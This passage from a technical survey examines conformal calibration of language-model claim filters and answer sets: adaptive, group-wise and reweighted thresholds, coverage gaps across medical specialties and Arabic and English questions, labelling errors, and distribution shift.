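The table shows coverage when Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated on all eight categories together, with an 80% target. The figures are averages over ten random splits. The last row, calculated from the others, gives the average distance from the target in percentage points.

| Category | Mistral, global | Mistral, adaptive | Gemma, global | Gemma, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
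| Inventions | 84.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 79.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| Artworks | 77.4% | 79.3% | 68.0% | 76.9% |
| Books | 82.0% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 82.2% |
| Cities | 78.3% | 79.1% | 86.4% | 77.2% |
| Movies | 81.8% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 79.6% |
| Landmarks | 73.5% | 79.5% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Events | 77.4% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| Average distance | 2.9 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

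The categories that fell short differed between the models. Landmarks had the lowest coverage with Mistral but met the target with Gemma, which did worst on artworks. A designer who had studied only Mistral and then protected landmarks would have missed the shortfall on artworks with Gemma.

Some of Mistral's gap could be due to chance, but Gemma's is far too large for that. With 300 answers per category, a global threshold would miss the target by about 1.7 points on average even if the categories did not really differ.

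A second version of the paper includes two more filters. One is a boosted filter of the kind Cherian and colleagues proposed. The other, a group-wise filter, receives the category labels and calibrates each category separately. The table gives the average distance from the target in percentage points.

| Model and target | Global | Boosted | Adaptive | Group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 80% | 3.60 | 1.63 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
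| Gemma, 80% | 6.45 | 2.12 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Mistral, 95% | 1.87 | – | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The group-wise filter came closest, as expected, since it is given the categories. But at the 80% target, the adaptive filter achieved 83% of the group-wise filter's improvement over the global threshold with Mistral and 94% with Gemma. At the 95% target, the adaptive filter raised coverage for landmarks from 90.6% to 94.7%, compared with 94.8% for the group-wise filter.

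These categories were a fairly easy test because their prompts form well-separated clusters in a plot of the embeddings, so the network could learn something close to one threshold per category. Other differences may be harder to detect from a prompt. Requests for biographies of a famous person and an obscure one can have nearly identical wording, and the embedding may not reflect how accurately the language model can write about each person.

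With Mistral and an 80% target, coverage for biographies also varied more between splits with the adaptive filter, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points compared with 2.9 for the global threshold. Part of this variation comes from testing on only about 90 answers per category, but that was true for both filters. Training the network adds another source of error, so a single calibrated filter may be further from the target than the averages suggest.

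Rubashevskii and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice questions from 16 subjects, where the output is a set of possible answers. For targets from 20% to 50%, the adaptive method kept coverage within a subject close to the target more often than a single threshold did.

### Most claims still disappear

Better coverage within categories did not make the answers much longer. In the first version of the experiment, average retention at the 80% target rose from about 16% to 19% with Mistral and from 17% to 19% with Gemma. In the second version, the global and adaptive filters kept nearly the same number of claims, about 3.7 per answer with Mistral and 4.6 to 4.8 with Gemma. Filtering removed about 82% of the correct claims.

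This is a poor result, because the adaptive filter kept slightly fewer claims than the trivial rule mentioned earlier would, which deletes whole answers at random. With an 80% target, that rule would keep 20% of the claims and guarantee at least 80% coverage in every category. The text left by the adaptive filter may well be more accurate, though.

The likely reason is that the scores do a poor job of separating false claims from true ones. Rubashevskii and colleagues used PR-AUC to compare how well six scoring methods identified false claims. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random one has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of claims that are false. The best method reached 0.36 for Mistral, against 0.19 for a random ranking, and 0.24 for Gemma, against 0.14. Changing the threshold from prompt to prompt cannot fix a poor ranking of the claims within one answer.

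### Why the guarantee covers only the average

The network can make bad predictions without breaking the overall guarantee. It is trained on separate data and fixed before calibration starts, so it treats calibration prompts and new prompts alike. The ratios are therefore exchangeable, and the usual ranking argument applies. If the network predicted the same positive number for every prompt, the method would produce a global threshold.

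Coverage for a particular kind of prompt is a different matter. Let c(x) be the coverage for prompts with features x. Let e(x) be the prediction error, measured as the coverage that the network's own threshold would give those prompts minus the target. Under some conditions on the distribution of scores, Plassier and colleagues prove that

|c(x) − (1−α) − e(x)| ≤ L × (|b − r/(n+1)| + 1/(4√(n+2)))

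Here b is the share of all prompts that the network's thresholds would protect without calibration, n is the number of calibration answers and r is the usual rank, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. L limits how sharply the scores for these prompts can differ from scores in general.

Suppose the network's thresholds would protect 80% of all answers but only 74% of answers about landmarks. Then e(x) is −6 points for landmarks, and their coverage will still be about 74% after calibration. With 960 calibration answers, the last term in the brackets is about 0.8 points. More calibration data would shrink that term but not the six-point error. Reducing that error requires a better network, more training data or a more informative embedding.

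Plassier and colleagues showed this in a simulation where they knew the perfect prediction and could add noise to it. The target was 90%. As the noise increased, coverage in the worst-served tenth of cases fell from 90% to 84%, then 75%, then 59%. Overall coverage stayed on target, so checking only the average would not have revealed the drop.

The method's main practical advantage over Gibbs and colleagues' conditional approach is speed. The conditional approach was 200 to 100,000 times slower in Plassier and colleagues' tests, but its guarantee also extends to weightings of the questions that the designer chooses.

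### A stronger guarantee for sets of answers

Ye and colleagues use that stronger approach in *Conditional Factuality Control*, which returns several candidate answers instead of filtering one. A verifier model scores the candidates, and lower scores are better. Coverage is the share of questions for which the system keeps at least one correct answer. The method fits the threshold as a function of chosen features, using quantile regression that includes the new question.

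This method guards against errors by keeping more candidates for hard questions, so it sets looser thresholds for hard questions than for easy ones. A claim filter instead deletes more claims when the question is hard.

As with the biography filter, the guarantee covers a weighting of the questions only if the features can express it. For GSM8K, the school mathematics questions, the features were the average verifier score and its square. These cannot isolate one band of difficulty, so the guarantee does not apply to the five bands in which the researchers measured coverage.

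They also offer a guarantee for systems that are calibrated once and then reused. The method uses a stricter error level, α − ε, where ε is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/N) and N is the number of calibration questions. The resulting thresholds then have at least 1 − α coverage, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over possible calibration sets. Ye and colleagues call this guarantee conditional, but their proof weights every question equally, so it applies to overall coverage for one calibration set, not coverage within each group. In their simulations they set δ to 0.90, so the guarantee had to hold for only 10% of possible calibration sets.

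The table compares coverage in the worst group under three methods. The "fitted" threshold comes from ordinary quantile regression, without the new question or the certificate's adjustment.

| Questions | Target | Single threshold | Fitted threshold | Certified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, ten groups | 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA, two groups | 80% | 65.1% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
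| GSM8K, five groups | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Flickr8k (image captions), five groups | 97% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

On real questions, nearly all of the improvement came from letting the threshold vary, and the formal correction added less than a point. The correction's apparent benefit was larger in the simulation, probably because the two methods fitted different curves there. Adding one question to 10,000 should barely move a fitted curve.

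Coverage in the worst group was still below the target in every case. One reason may be that the model sometimes produces no correct candidate, and then no threshold can help. On GSM8K, the certified version already kept an average of 4.6 of the five candidates, so it had little room to improve by keeping more. A claim filter can always meet its target by returning an empty answer, so it does not have this limit.

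The certified version's coverage in the worst group depended heavily on which features it used. On TriviaQA with a 70% target, that coverage was 69.2% when the features identified the two groups, but only 53.2% when the single feature was how much the sampled answers varied and 57.4% when the single feature was the worst verifier score.

Shortening the output can also undo the protection. Ye and colleagues tested a version that cuts off the list after the best-scoring candidate. On TriviaQA with an 80% target, it returned an average of 1.2 candidates instead of 1.7, but overall coverage fell to 76.2%. Coverage in the worst group was 65.4%, about the same as with a single threshold.

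### When nobody knows the relevant attribute

Sometimes the attribute that matters is unknown, or too sensitive to ask about. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, propose a method for classifiers in such cases. Instead of putting each case in one group, it learns a few typical distributions of scores and describes each case as a weighted mix of them:

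F(s | x) = w₁(x)F₁(s) + … + w_K(x)F_K(s)

Each F_k(s) is the share of scores at or below s in one typical distribution, and the weights w_k(x) add up to 1. Suppose a patient's case has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a score of 0.5 is at the 90th percentile of the first distribution and the 60th percentile of the second. The transformed score is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81. The method then calibrates one cutoff on these transformed scores.

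As with the adaptive filter, the guarantee is only marginal. Coverage in a group is at least 1−α−Δ, where Δ is the largest difference between the distribution of transformed scores in the group and in the whole population. If the learned mixes were exactly right, Δ would be zero for every group, including groups nobody had thought of, but in practice its size is unknown.

The researchers tested the method with a 90% target on four datasets and used group attributes only to evaluate the results. The table shows the average distance between each group's coverage and the target, in percentage points.

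| Dataset | Single threshold | Stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated heart diagnoses | 14.5 | 4.2 |
| Nursery school admissions | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Breast tissue images (BACH) | 15.7 | 6.2 |

The improvement on the hospital records is large, but groups in the admissions data were still almost 12 points from the target on average. Without group labels, a designer could not tell which of these situations applied. None of the datasets contained claims from a language model, so the results may not apply to language model answers, where one false claim can make the whole answer fail.

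### Group labels are still needed for testing

None of these methods requires users to state their group, and the adaptive filter does not need group labels during calibration either. By contrast, Noh and colleagues' per-group calibration must assign every new answer to a group, which a public chatbot often cannot do reliably.

Checking whether the learned thresholds work still requires a test set with group labels, large enough to measure coverage in each group. A designer who has such labels can combine the two approaches. The network can predict a threshold for each prompt, and the designer can then calibrate the ratios separately within a few groups where failure would be most serious. The usual proof applies within each of those groups, provided that the system can identify a new question's group and each group has enough calibration answers. For all other distinctions between prompts,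 protection would still depend on the network's predictions.

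## Medical specialties and types of clinical question

A hospital would want to know whether a system that meets a 90% target overall also meets it in neurology or pediatrics. The medical tests described so far, such as those that grouped consumer questions by intent, cannot show this. Testing by specialty is easier with exam questions, which come with an answer key.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested language models on exam questions from eleven specialties. Coverage differed among the six common specialties by no more than would be expected by chance. Every model appeared to do very badly on speech-language pathology, but probably because of errors in the answer key. A later study of Arabic and English questions points to a more serious problem. Coverage was on target in both languages, but the answers that looked most certain were wrong much more often than the target allows.

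### Sets of answer options

Testoni and Calixto used 1,810 questions with four options each. S-MedQA supplied 870 of them, 145 for each common specialty. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) describes how S-MedQA was made. A language model assigned questions from two older exam collections to specialties, and people checked the labels. The other 940 questions came from *MedExQA*, for which Kim, Wu and colleagues (2024) gathered mock tests and online exams in five fields largely missing from earlier medical benchmarks.

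Ten open models and three from OpenAI, all released between 2023 and 2025, answered the questions. For the coverage test, Testoni and Calixto used three open models of the same size: Llama-3.1-70B (general-purpose), DeepSeek-R1-70B (which writes out its reasoning) and OpenBioLLM-70B (trained further on biomedical text). Each model answered every question 20 times, with the options in a new order each time.

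1. For each calibration question, compute 1 minus the share of the 20 answers that chose the correct option.
2. Take the 90th percentile of these scores as the threshold.
3. For a new question, compute the same score for every option and return all those at or below the threshold.

Each model had one threshold for all specialties, set on 1,920 questions. The thresholds were 0.65 for Llama, 0.75 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for OpenBioLLM, so an option needed at least 7, 5 or 4 of the 20 votes, respectively, to be included in that model's set. If option A received 12 votes, B 5 and C 3, Llama's set would contain only A, and the other two models' sets would contain A and B.

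Coverage here is the share of questions whose answer set contains the correct option. An answer set fails if it omits that option, whereas a filtered answer fails if it keeps even one of what may be many false claims. As with Ye and colleagues' sets of candidate answers, the method responds to uncertainty by adding options rather than deleting claims as a filter does. A set of all four options never fails, and neither does an empty filtered answer, but both are useless to the reader. A filter's coverage also depends on the number of claims in an answer, which has no counterpart in multiple-choice questions.

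The coverage figures for each specialty therefore do not predict how well a claim filter would work in that specialty. But both methods use a single threshold and offer a guarantee that holds only on average, and judging whether a gap is real involves the same statistics for both.

### Coverage by specialty

The table shows coverage, then the average number of options per set, for a 90% target. Each specialty has 145 questions, except two, which have 144 for Llama.

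| Specialty | Llama | DeepSeek | OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 83.4%, 1.06 | 94.5%, 1.21 | 92.4%, 1.43 |
| Gastroenterology | 83.4%, 1.11 | 91.0%, 1.14 | 89.0%, 1.38 |
| Infectious diseases | 83.3%, 1.08 | 92.4%, 1.16 | 86.2%, 1.40 |
| Neurology | 85.4%, 1.10 | 95.2%, 1.21 | 91.0%, 1.43 |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 89.7%, 1.10 | 93.1%, 1.16 | 89.7%, 1.32 |
| Pediatrics | 87.6%, 1.04 | 96.6%, 1.21 | 92.4%, 1.42 |
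| All six | 85.5%, 1.08 | 93.8%, 1.18 | 90.1%, 1.40 |

The gap in coverage between the best and worst specialty was 6.4 points for Llama, 5.5 for DeepSeek and 6.2 for OpenBioLLM. Samples of this size would produce gaps of about 7, 5 and 6 points even if each model's true coverage were the same in all six specialties, so the table is not evidence that coverage depends on specialty. For all three models, coverage was above average in pediatrics and below average in gastroenterology and infectious diseases. But the models answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard ones could have lowered coverage for all three.

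The test could also easily have missed a real difference, because with 145 questions per specialty it could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for Llama's overall shortfall. Llama fell 4.5 points below the target, while chance would typically move overall coverage by about 1.2 points with this many calibration and test questions. Tied scores cannot explain the shortfall either. Votes out of 20 produce many ties, but the method keeps options that score exactly at the threshold, so ties can only raise coverage. They may be why DeepSeek overshot the target.

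Testoni and Calixto attribute Llama's result to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone should not cause a shortfall, because calibration would correct for it by loosening the threshold. The calibration questions must also have differed from the test questions in some way that affected Llama's performance, which breaks the assumption of exchangeability. For example, Llama's training data might have included more of the calibration questions than the test questions.

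The method changed Llama's answers little. The option with the most votes was correct for 82.7% of the questions, and Llama's sets contained the correct answer less than three percentage points more often. For OpenBioLLM, the figures were 79.9% for the top option and 90.1% for the sets, but its sets were larger. A looser threshold could have helped Llama, since at least one of its 20 answers was correct for 95.4% of the questions.

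The calibration set contained 320 questions from each specialty, enough to set a separate threshold for each. With that many questions, realised coverage would typically vary by about 1.7 points in each specialty. Separate thresholds could have corrected some of Llama's shortfall only if the shortfall had come from differences between specialties, and the test gives little sign of that.

### Coverage by type of question

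Testoni and Calixto also had a language model sort the questions into six types, and its labels matched a person's for 94 of 100 questions. The next table uses the same 870 questions as the last one, with group sizes calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Type | Questions | Llama | DeepSeek | OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 493 | 85.2%, 1.09 | 95.3%, 1.19 | 89.7%, 1.44 |
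| Treatment | 258 | 86.8%, 1.09 | 92.2%, 1.17 | 91.1%, 1.34 |
| Diagnostic test | 53 | 86.8%, 1.06 | 90.6%, 1.09 | 94.3%, 1.34 |
| Other | 46 | 82.6%, 1.07 | 91.3%, 1.24 | 87.0%, 1.37 |
| Definition | 15 | 80.0%, 1.00 | 93.3%, 1.13 | 86.7%, 1.27 |

Testoni and Calixto single out definitions as a category where OpenBioLLM misses the target, but the shortfall could be noise. The 86.7% result is 13 of 15 questions, and one more success would have brought it to 93.3%. With 15 questions and 90% coverage, chance typically moves the result by almost eight points. For diagnostic tests, chance typically moves it by about four points, so the differences there could also be noise.

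Diagnosis and treatment have enough questions for a useful comparison. DeepSeek's coverage was three points higher for diagnosis than for treatment, while Llama's and OpenBioLLM's were between one and two points lower. Chance could account for all of these differences. The clearest failure was Llama's coverage on diagnosis, which was 4.8 points below target, when chance would typically move it by about 1.4 points. This reflects Llama's overall shortfall rather than a particular weakness in diagnosis.

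The coverage results do not include the sixth type, procedures and operations, which made up only about five of the 870 questions. Yet it was the hardest type across the full set of 1,810 questions, with accuracy between 44% and 72% for the open models, compared with 65% to 87% for definitions.

### Rare specialties were not harder

The coverage test also left out all five under-represented specialties. MedExQA sets aside only five development questions for each, fewer than the nine that a 90% target requires. For these specialties, Testoni and Calixto report accuracy and how well the models' uncertainty matched that accuracy, but not coverage.

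This table shows accuracy for five of the models. The middle columns are averages over specialties. The four under-represented fields are biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology and occupational therapy.

| Model | Six common specialties | Four under-represented specialties | Speech-language pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.5% | 75.3% | 28.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 75.2% | 88.5% | 34.5% |
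| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.2% | 88.8% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 84.7% | 89.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 31.2% |

All thirteen models did better on average in these four fields than in the common specialties. A designer who set stricter thresholds for rarely tested specialties, assuming that models were weaker in them, would have been wrong four times out of five.

However, the comparison does not show that models know more about occupational therapy than about cardiology, because the two groups of questions come from different exams. A typical S-MedQA question describes a patient's history, symptoms and test results, then asks for the most likely diagnosis. One of MedExQA's occupational therapy questions asks which structure carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. A fair test of the effect of a specialty's rarity would need questions of similar difficulty in every specialty.

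Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model's uncertainty predicts its errors. GPT-4.1 answered about 90% of questions correctly in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but agreement between its repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in cardiology (AUROC 0.90, where 0.5 is chance) than in gastroenterology (0.75). If that difference were real, a method based on agreement would need larger answer sets in gastroenterology or would have to delete more claims. But each AUROC depends on only about 15 wrong answers, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

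### The speech-language pathology questions

The ten open models scored between 27% and 35% on the 130 speech-language pathology questions, and the three OpenAI models scored about 31%. Guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in earlier models and concluded that language models, including GPT-4, do not understand the field well.

Errors in the answer key would fit the results better, because stronger models did much better than weaker ones on other subjects but scored almost the same here. Suppose only a third of the keyed answers are correct, and a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. A model that knows 75% of the answers would then score 31%, one that knows 91% would score 32%, and one that knows all of them would score 33%.

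Two other findings point the same way.

- Kim and colleagues had people grade the models' answers and explanations on the five development questions. Both versions of GPT-4 received full marks in speech-language pathology, although each had scored about 31% on the test questions. A model with a true accuracy of 31% would get five questions right in a row only about 0.3% of the time.
- Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh (2026), in *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, gave GPT-5 100 questions from materials for the field's board exam. It answered 83 correctly. GPT-5 is a newer model and the questions were different, but the subject is clearly not beyond language models.

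This evidence is indirect, and the five development questions could have been easy. But many answer keys could plausibly have gone wrong at once, because Kim and colleagues shuffled the answer options before releasing the questions. If the key for this one specialty did not match the new order, most of its letters would be wrong.

The easiest check would be to compare the answer key with the two written explanations that accompany every MedExQA question. In *ptb medexqa*, an online copy of the data, the explanations for all five speech-language pathology development questions support the keyed answer. The same comparison for the 130 test questions would reveal any disagreements. Speech-language pathologists could then answer the questions without seeing the key, which would also catch errors that the key and explanations share.

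The models' repeated answers can also help show whether the model or the answer key is wrong. A model that does not know the answer should often change its choice when the options are reordered. A model that chooses the same unkeyed option every time either has a firm misconception or is right, and it is more likely to be right if unrelated models choose that option too. Testoni and Calixto's calibration scores should reflect this consistency, but the score of 0.016 they print for GPT-4.1 on these questions cannot be correct. The score averages two measures of error, and one of them alone would be at least 0.21, given the model's 31% accuracy and confidence that did not separate right from wrong answers.

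Separate calibration would treat model errors and answer-key errors the same way. Larger answer sets or stricter filtering would protect users from model errors, but a claim filter calibrated on a wrong key would delete true claims to meet a meaningless target. A wrong key may also have affected the results by question type. These 130 questions count towards the accuracy for each type, so a type that contains many of them would look harder than it is. They did not affect the coverage tables.

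### Arabic and English calibrated separately

Calibrating each group separately can succeed for every group and still leave a problem within a group. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B, on 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. Mariya built the answer sets from the probability each model gave to each option's letter, so the models did not need to answer a question repeatedly.

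Each model had its own threshold for each language. Mariya tested targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, using both the models' raw probabilities and a less extreme version of them. In all 24 settings, average coverage over 100 random splits was within 0.6 percentage points of the target.

The sets were often uninformative, though. At the 90% target with the adjusted probabilities, the average English set included 63% of the options for Qwen and 86% for Jais. For Arabic questions, the averages were 78% for Qwen and 89% for Jais. Including each option at random with 90% probability would achieve the same coverage, so Jais's sets were barely better than random ones.

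### Sets with a single option

A reader will probably trust a set with one option most, because it looks like a definite answer. The table shows how Qwen's coverage varied with set size, using raw probabilities and a 90% target. The coverage figures for the middle row are calculated from the others.

| Options in the set | English, share of questions | English, coverage | Arabic, share of questions | Arabic, coverage |
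|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 83.8% | 13% | 70.8% |
| More than one, but not all | 37% | about 87% | 35% | about 83% |
| All | 33% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Any number | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 90.2% |

Sets that contain every option always include the correct answer, so they offset failures among other sets in the overall coverage rate. In Arabic, more than half of the questions received such a set, so one-option sets could be wrong 29% of the time without pulling overall coverage below 90%. In English, one-option sets made up 30% of the sets but about half of the failures.

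The cause is that Qwen often gave very high probability to wrong options. It gave more than 99% probability to its chosen option on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those choices were correct. For Arabic, the figures were 55% and 52%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's log-probabilities by a single number, removed most of the overall mismatch between confidence and accuracy. One-option sets became rarer and more accurate, but were still right only 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic.

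These results do not show that the Arabic language itself makes Qwen less reliable, because the two benchmarks also cover different subjects at different levels, and some Arabic questions have five or six options. Whatever the cause, a separate threshold for each language guaranteed the average within that language but did not protect the answers that looked most certain.

Coverage also varied between subjects within each language. With the adjusted probabilities, it was lowest for microbiology in English (81.2%, 74 questions) and surgery in Arabic (78.3%, 128 questions). The microbiology result could be chance, since it is the lowest of many subjects and coverage in a group that small typically varies by 3.5 points. The surgery result is probably a real gap, because it is almost 12 points below target, more than four times the typical variation for a group of its size.

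Claim filters share the weakness seen in Rehman and Yeh's experiment, but it comes from empty answers rather than sets that contain every option. Calibrating a filter separately for each specialty would not change how empty answers count.

A designer could instead use the model's apparent certainty as one way to group questions. Certainty can be measured before calibration by the probability of the model's top option or the factuality scores of an answer's claims. The size of the final set cannot define the groups directly, because it depends on the threshold that calibration chooses. If questions were divided into bands by one of the available measures and each band were calibrated separately, coverage would be guaranteed within every band.

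This would make the most confident answers safer but many of them less definite. Among the fifth of Arabic questions on which Qwen was most confident, its top choice was wrong 35% of the time, so the method would have to add options for at least a quarter of those questions to reach 90% coverage. In English, the top choice was wrong only 10% of the time in the most confident fifth, so most of those questions could still have a single option.

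## Wrong labels, changed questions and newer models

A group can have its own threshold and plenty of calibration answers and still miss its coverage target. The guarantee applies only when the labels are right, new questions resemble the calibration questions, and the same models write and score the answers. When Noh and colleagues calibrated a medical filter on easier questions than it later received, coverage fell from about 80% to as little as 65% in one group.

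### True claims that count as false

In the biography and medical data from Cherian and colleagues, a true claim is labeled false if the reference text leaves it out. Chen and colleagues similarly told gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to mark a claim false if the reference text contradicted it, did not support it well or left the matter unclear.

Suppose a biography correctly says that a chemist once taught in Leeds. If her three-sentence Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, the labeller will reject the claim. A film star's page is much more likely to include such details, so this error should be more common for obscure people.

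In the invented example below, a filter leaves five claims in every biography, and 90% of the biographies in each group contain no false claims. The labeller marks every false claim as false, but also marks some true ones as false.

| | Well-known people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 90% | 90% |
| True claims that the labeller rejects | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it accepts five true claims | 95% | 77% |
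| Measured coverage | 86% | 70% |

The labels show a 16-point gap that does not exist, so calibrating each group separately would raise the threshold for obscure people. Even if the filter removed every false claim, their biographies would reach a measured 90% only with two claims or fewer, because 0.95² is about 90% and 0.95³ is about 86%. For well-known people, the limit would be ten claims.

The opposite error, accepting false claims, can hide a real gap in coverage. Suppose actual coverage is 90% for well-known people and 75% for obscure ones, and each failed biography contains one false claim. If the labeller accepts 60% of the false claims about obscure people, perhaps because the search program found a passage about a namesake, their measured coverage is 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 90%.

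Accepting false claims is the more dangerous error because it breaks the guarantee, while rejecting true claims only makes the filter stricter than necessary.

Wrong labels may account for some of the gap in the global threshold's coverage, which was 74% for biographies with low page views and 85% for those with high page views. The filter kept about 3% of the claims about people with few views, or roughly 0.8 claims per biography. For wrong labels to explain all 11 points, the labeller would have to have wrongly rejected about one in seven of these kept claims. If it wrongly rejected one in twenty, wrong labels would explain about four points.

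### Checking the labels

Chen and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano's labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%. The students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

Chen and colleagues say this supports using the model, since it matched the students about as well as the students matched each other. But the figures also show how uncertain such labels are. Because every label is either true or false, the three rates add up to 1 plus twice the share of claims on which all three labellers agreed. That share is therefore about 63%, and the model disagreed with both students on about 10% of the claims. If the students were right in those cases, and the errors were independent, an answer with five remaining claims would have at least one wrong label 41% of the time.

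A group guarantee depends on whether the labelling errors mark false claims as true or true claims as false, and on whether they are more common in some groups. Chen and colleagues report only overall agreement, so we can't determine either from their audit. Cherian and colleagues used an older labeller, GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose error rate may differ.

A designer would need to check about 430 claims in each of two groups to distinguish a 5% labelling error rate in one from a 10% rate in the other. Starting with the claims that affect the threshold is more efficient. If a filter allows no false claims, an answer's conformity score usually depends only on the highest-scoring claim labelled false. People could check that claim in each calibration answer and, if the label was wrong, move on to the next-highest claim labelled false. They would also have to check the claims that scored higher, in case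 the labeller had accepted a false one.

### A new mix of questions

Separate thresholds do protect against one common change, a shift in how often each group comes up. In the earlier example with an 80% target, a single threshold gave 86% coverage for well-known people, who were 70% of the total, and 66% for obscure people. If the proportions reverse, overall coverage falls to 0.3 × 86% + 0.7 × 66% = 72%. With separate thresholds, each group has 80% coverage, so overall coverage stays at 80% whatever the proportions. Each group's guarantee depends only on how a new answer compares with calibration answers from the same group, not on how often the group comes up.

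Cherian and colleagues' conditional filter has the same protection if the new mix of questions matches a weighting included when the filter was fitted, and if the probabilities of claims and labels for a given question and answer have not changed.

This protection doesn't cover changes within a group. In the earlier example, a group of 200 athletes with 90% coverage and 100 scientists with 60% coverage met its 80% target exactly. If users later ask about 100 athletes and 200 scientists, the group's coverage falls to 70%, even though its threshold and its share of all questions stay the same.

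### Calibrated on easy questions, used on hard ones

Noh and colleagues tested a change of this kind with MACI, their per-group filter. They sorted the MedLFQA medical answers by how strongly repeated answers supported their claims. Answers with strong support went into the calibration pool, and answers with weak support, which are more likely to contain false claims, went into the test pool. (An appendix swaps the names of the two pools, but only the main text's version fits the results.)

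The table shows coverage and then retention in the three risk groups. The last column is for a corrected version of the filter.

| Target | Risk group | MACI | MACI with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Low | 68%, 83% | 76%, 72% |
| | Medium | 65%, 77% | 84%, 56% |
| | High | 77%, 62% | 75%, 67% |
| 90% | Low | 85%, 57% | 93%, 35% |
| | Medium | 82%, 55% | 94%, 27% |
| | High | 88%, 39% | 89%, 38% |
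| 95% | Low | 94%, 34% | 95%, 29% |
| | Medium | 87%, 42% | 96%, 19% |
| | High | 92%, 27% | 93%, 28% |

Without the change in questions, MACI's coverage at the 80% target was 79% or 80% in every group. With the harder questions, coverage fell most in the groups with low and medium risk scores.

### Reweighting the calibration answers

A designer who has some of the new questions, even without labels, can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble them. The weight is the *density ratio*:

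r(x) = frequency of features x among new questions / frequency of x among calibration questions

Of the ten invented conformity scores from earlier, five are for questions about well-known people (0.15, 0.28, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.63) and five are for questions about obscure people (0.34, 0.55, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.93). If 80% of new questions are about obscure people, each score in the obscure group has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each score in the well-known group has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Calculating the threshold for a new question about an obscure person then takes three steps.

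1. Add up the ten weights, which gives 10.
2. Add 1.6 for the new answer's own unknown score, which the method treats as infinitely high. The total is 11.6.
3. Go up the list of scores until the running total of weights reaches 80% of 11.6, or 9.28.

The running total is 8.4 at a score of 0.81 and 10 at 0.93, so the threshold is 0.93. Without weights it was 0.81.

Real questions differ in too many ways to count how common each combination of features is, so researchers train a classifier to distinguish new questions from calibration questions. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a question an 80% chance of being new, the question's density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

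Noh and colleagues' classifier used the average and spread of an answer's agreement scores, along with the lengths of the question and answer. They then randomly sampled answers from the old calibration set, in proportion to their density ratios, to form a new one and ran MACI on it as usual.

This reduced the mean distance between coverage and the target across the three groups from 10 percentage points to about 4 at the 80% target, from 5 to about 3 at the 90% target, and from 4 to 1 at the 95% target. But at the 80% target, coverage in the high-risk group fell from 77% to 75%, while coverage in the medium-risk group overshot the target. Noh and colleagues describe retention as comparable, which is true of the high-risk group, but in the medium-risk group it fell by about half at the 90% and 95% targets.

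One likely reason for the mixed result is that the two pools had little in common. The classifier could usually tell them apart, with an AUROC of 0.943. Few calibration answers could therefore have resembled the new ones, so the resampled set must have repeated those few many times.

### How much useful data remains

Reweighting can leave a large calibration set with very little useful data. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use the *effective sample size* to describe this:

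effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For example, if 1,400 calibration answers each have a weight of 0.1 and another 100 each have a weight of 10, the effective sample size is 1,140² / 10,014, or about 130. With an 80% target, coverage would typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points from one calibration set to another, compared with one point for 1,500 equally weighted answers. Dividing the data into groups would increase the variation.

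A new question that looks nothing like the calibration questions can have a weight so large that the threshold becomes infinite, and a claim filter would then delete everything. Lin and colleagues replace that weight with the largest weight of any calibration question, which gives one threshold for the whole batch of new questions.

Tests of the reweighting method used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. They covered all 272 ordered pairs of subjects for 16 open models, with a 90% coverage target. With ordinary calibration, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls less common, but the answer sets grew modestly.

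Lin and colleagues conclude that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage improved most where ordinary calibration had failed worst. But enlarging every set would also help most where there were the most failures to fix. A better test would compare the method with ordinary calibration at a stricter target, chosen so that both produced sets of the same average size.

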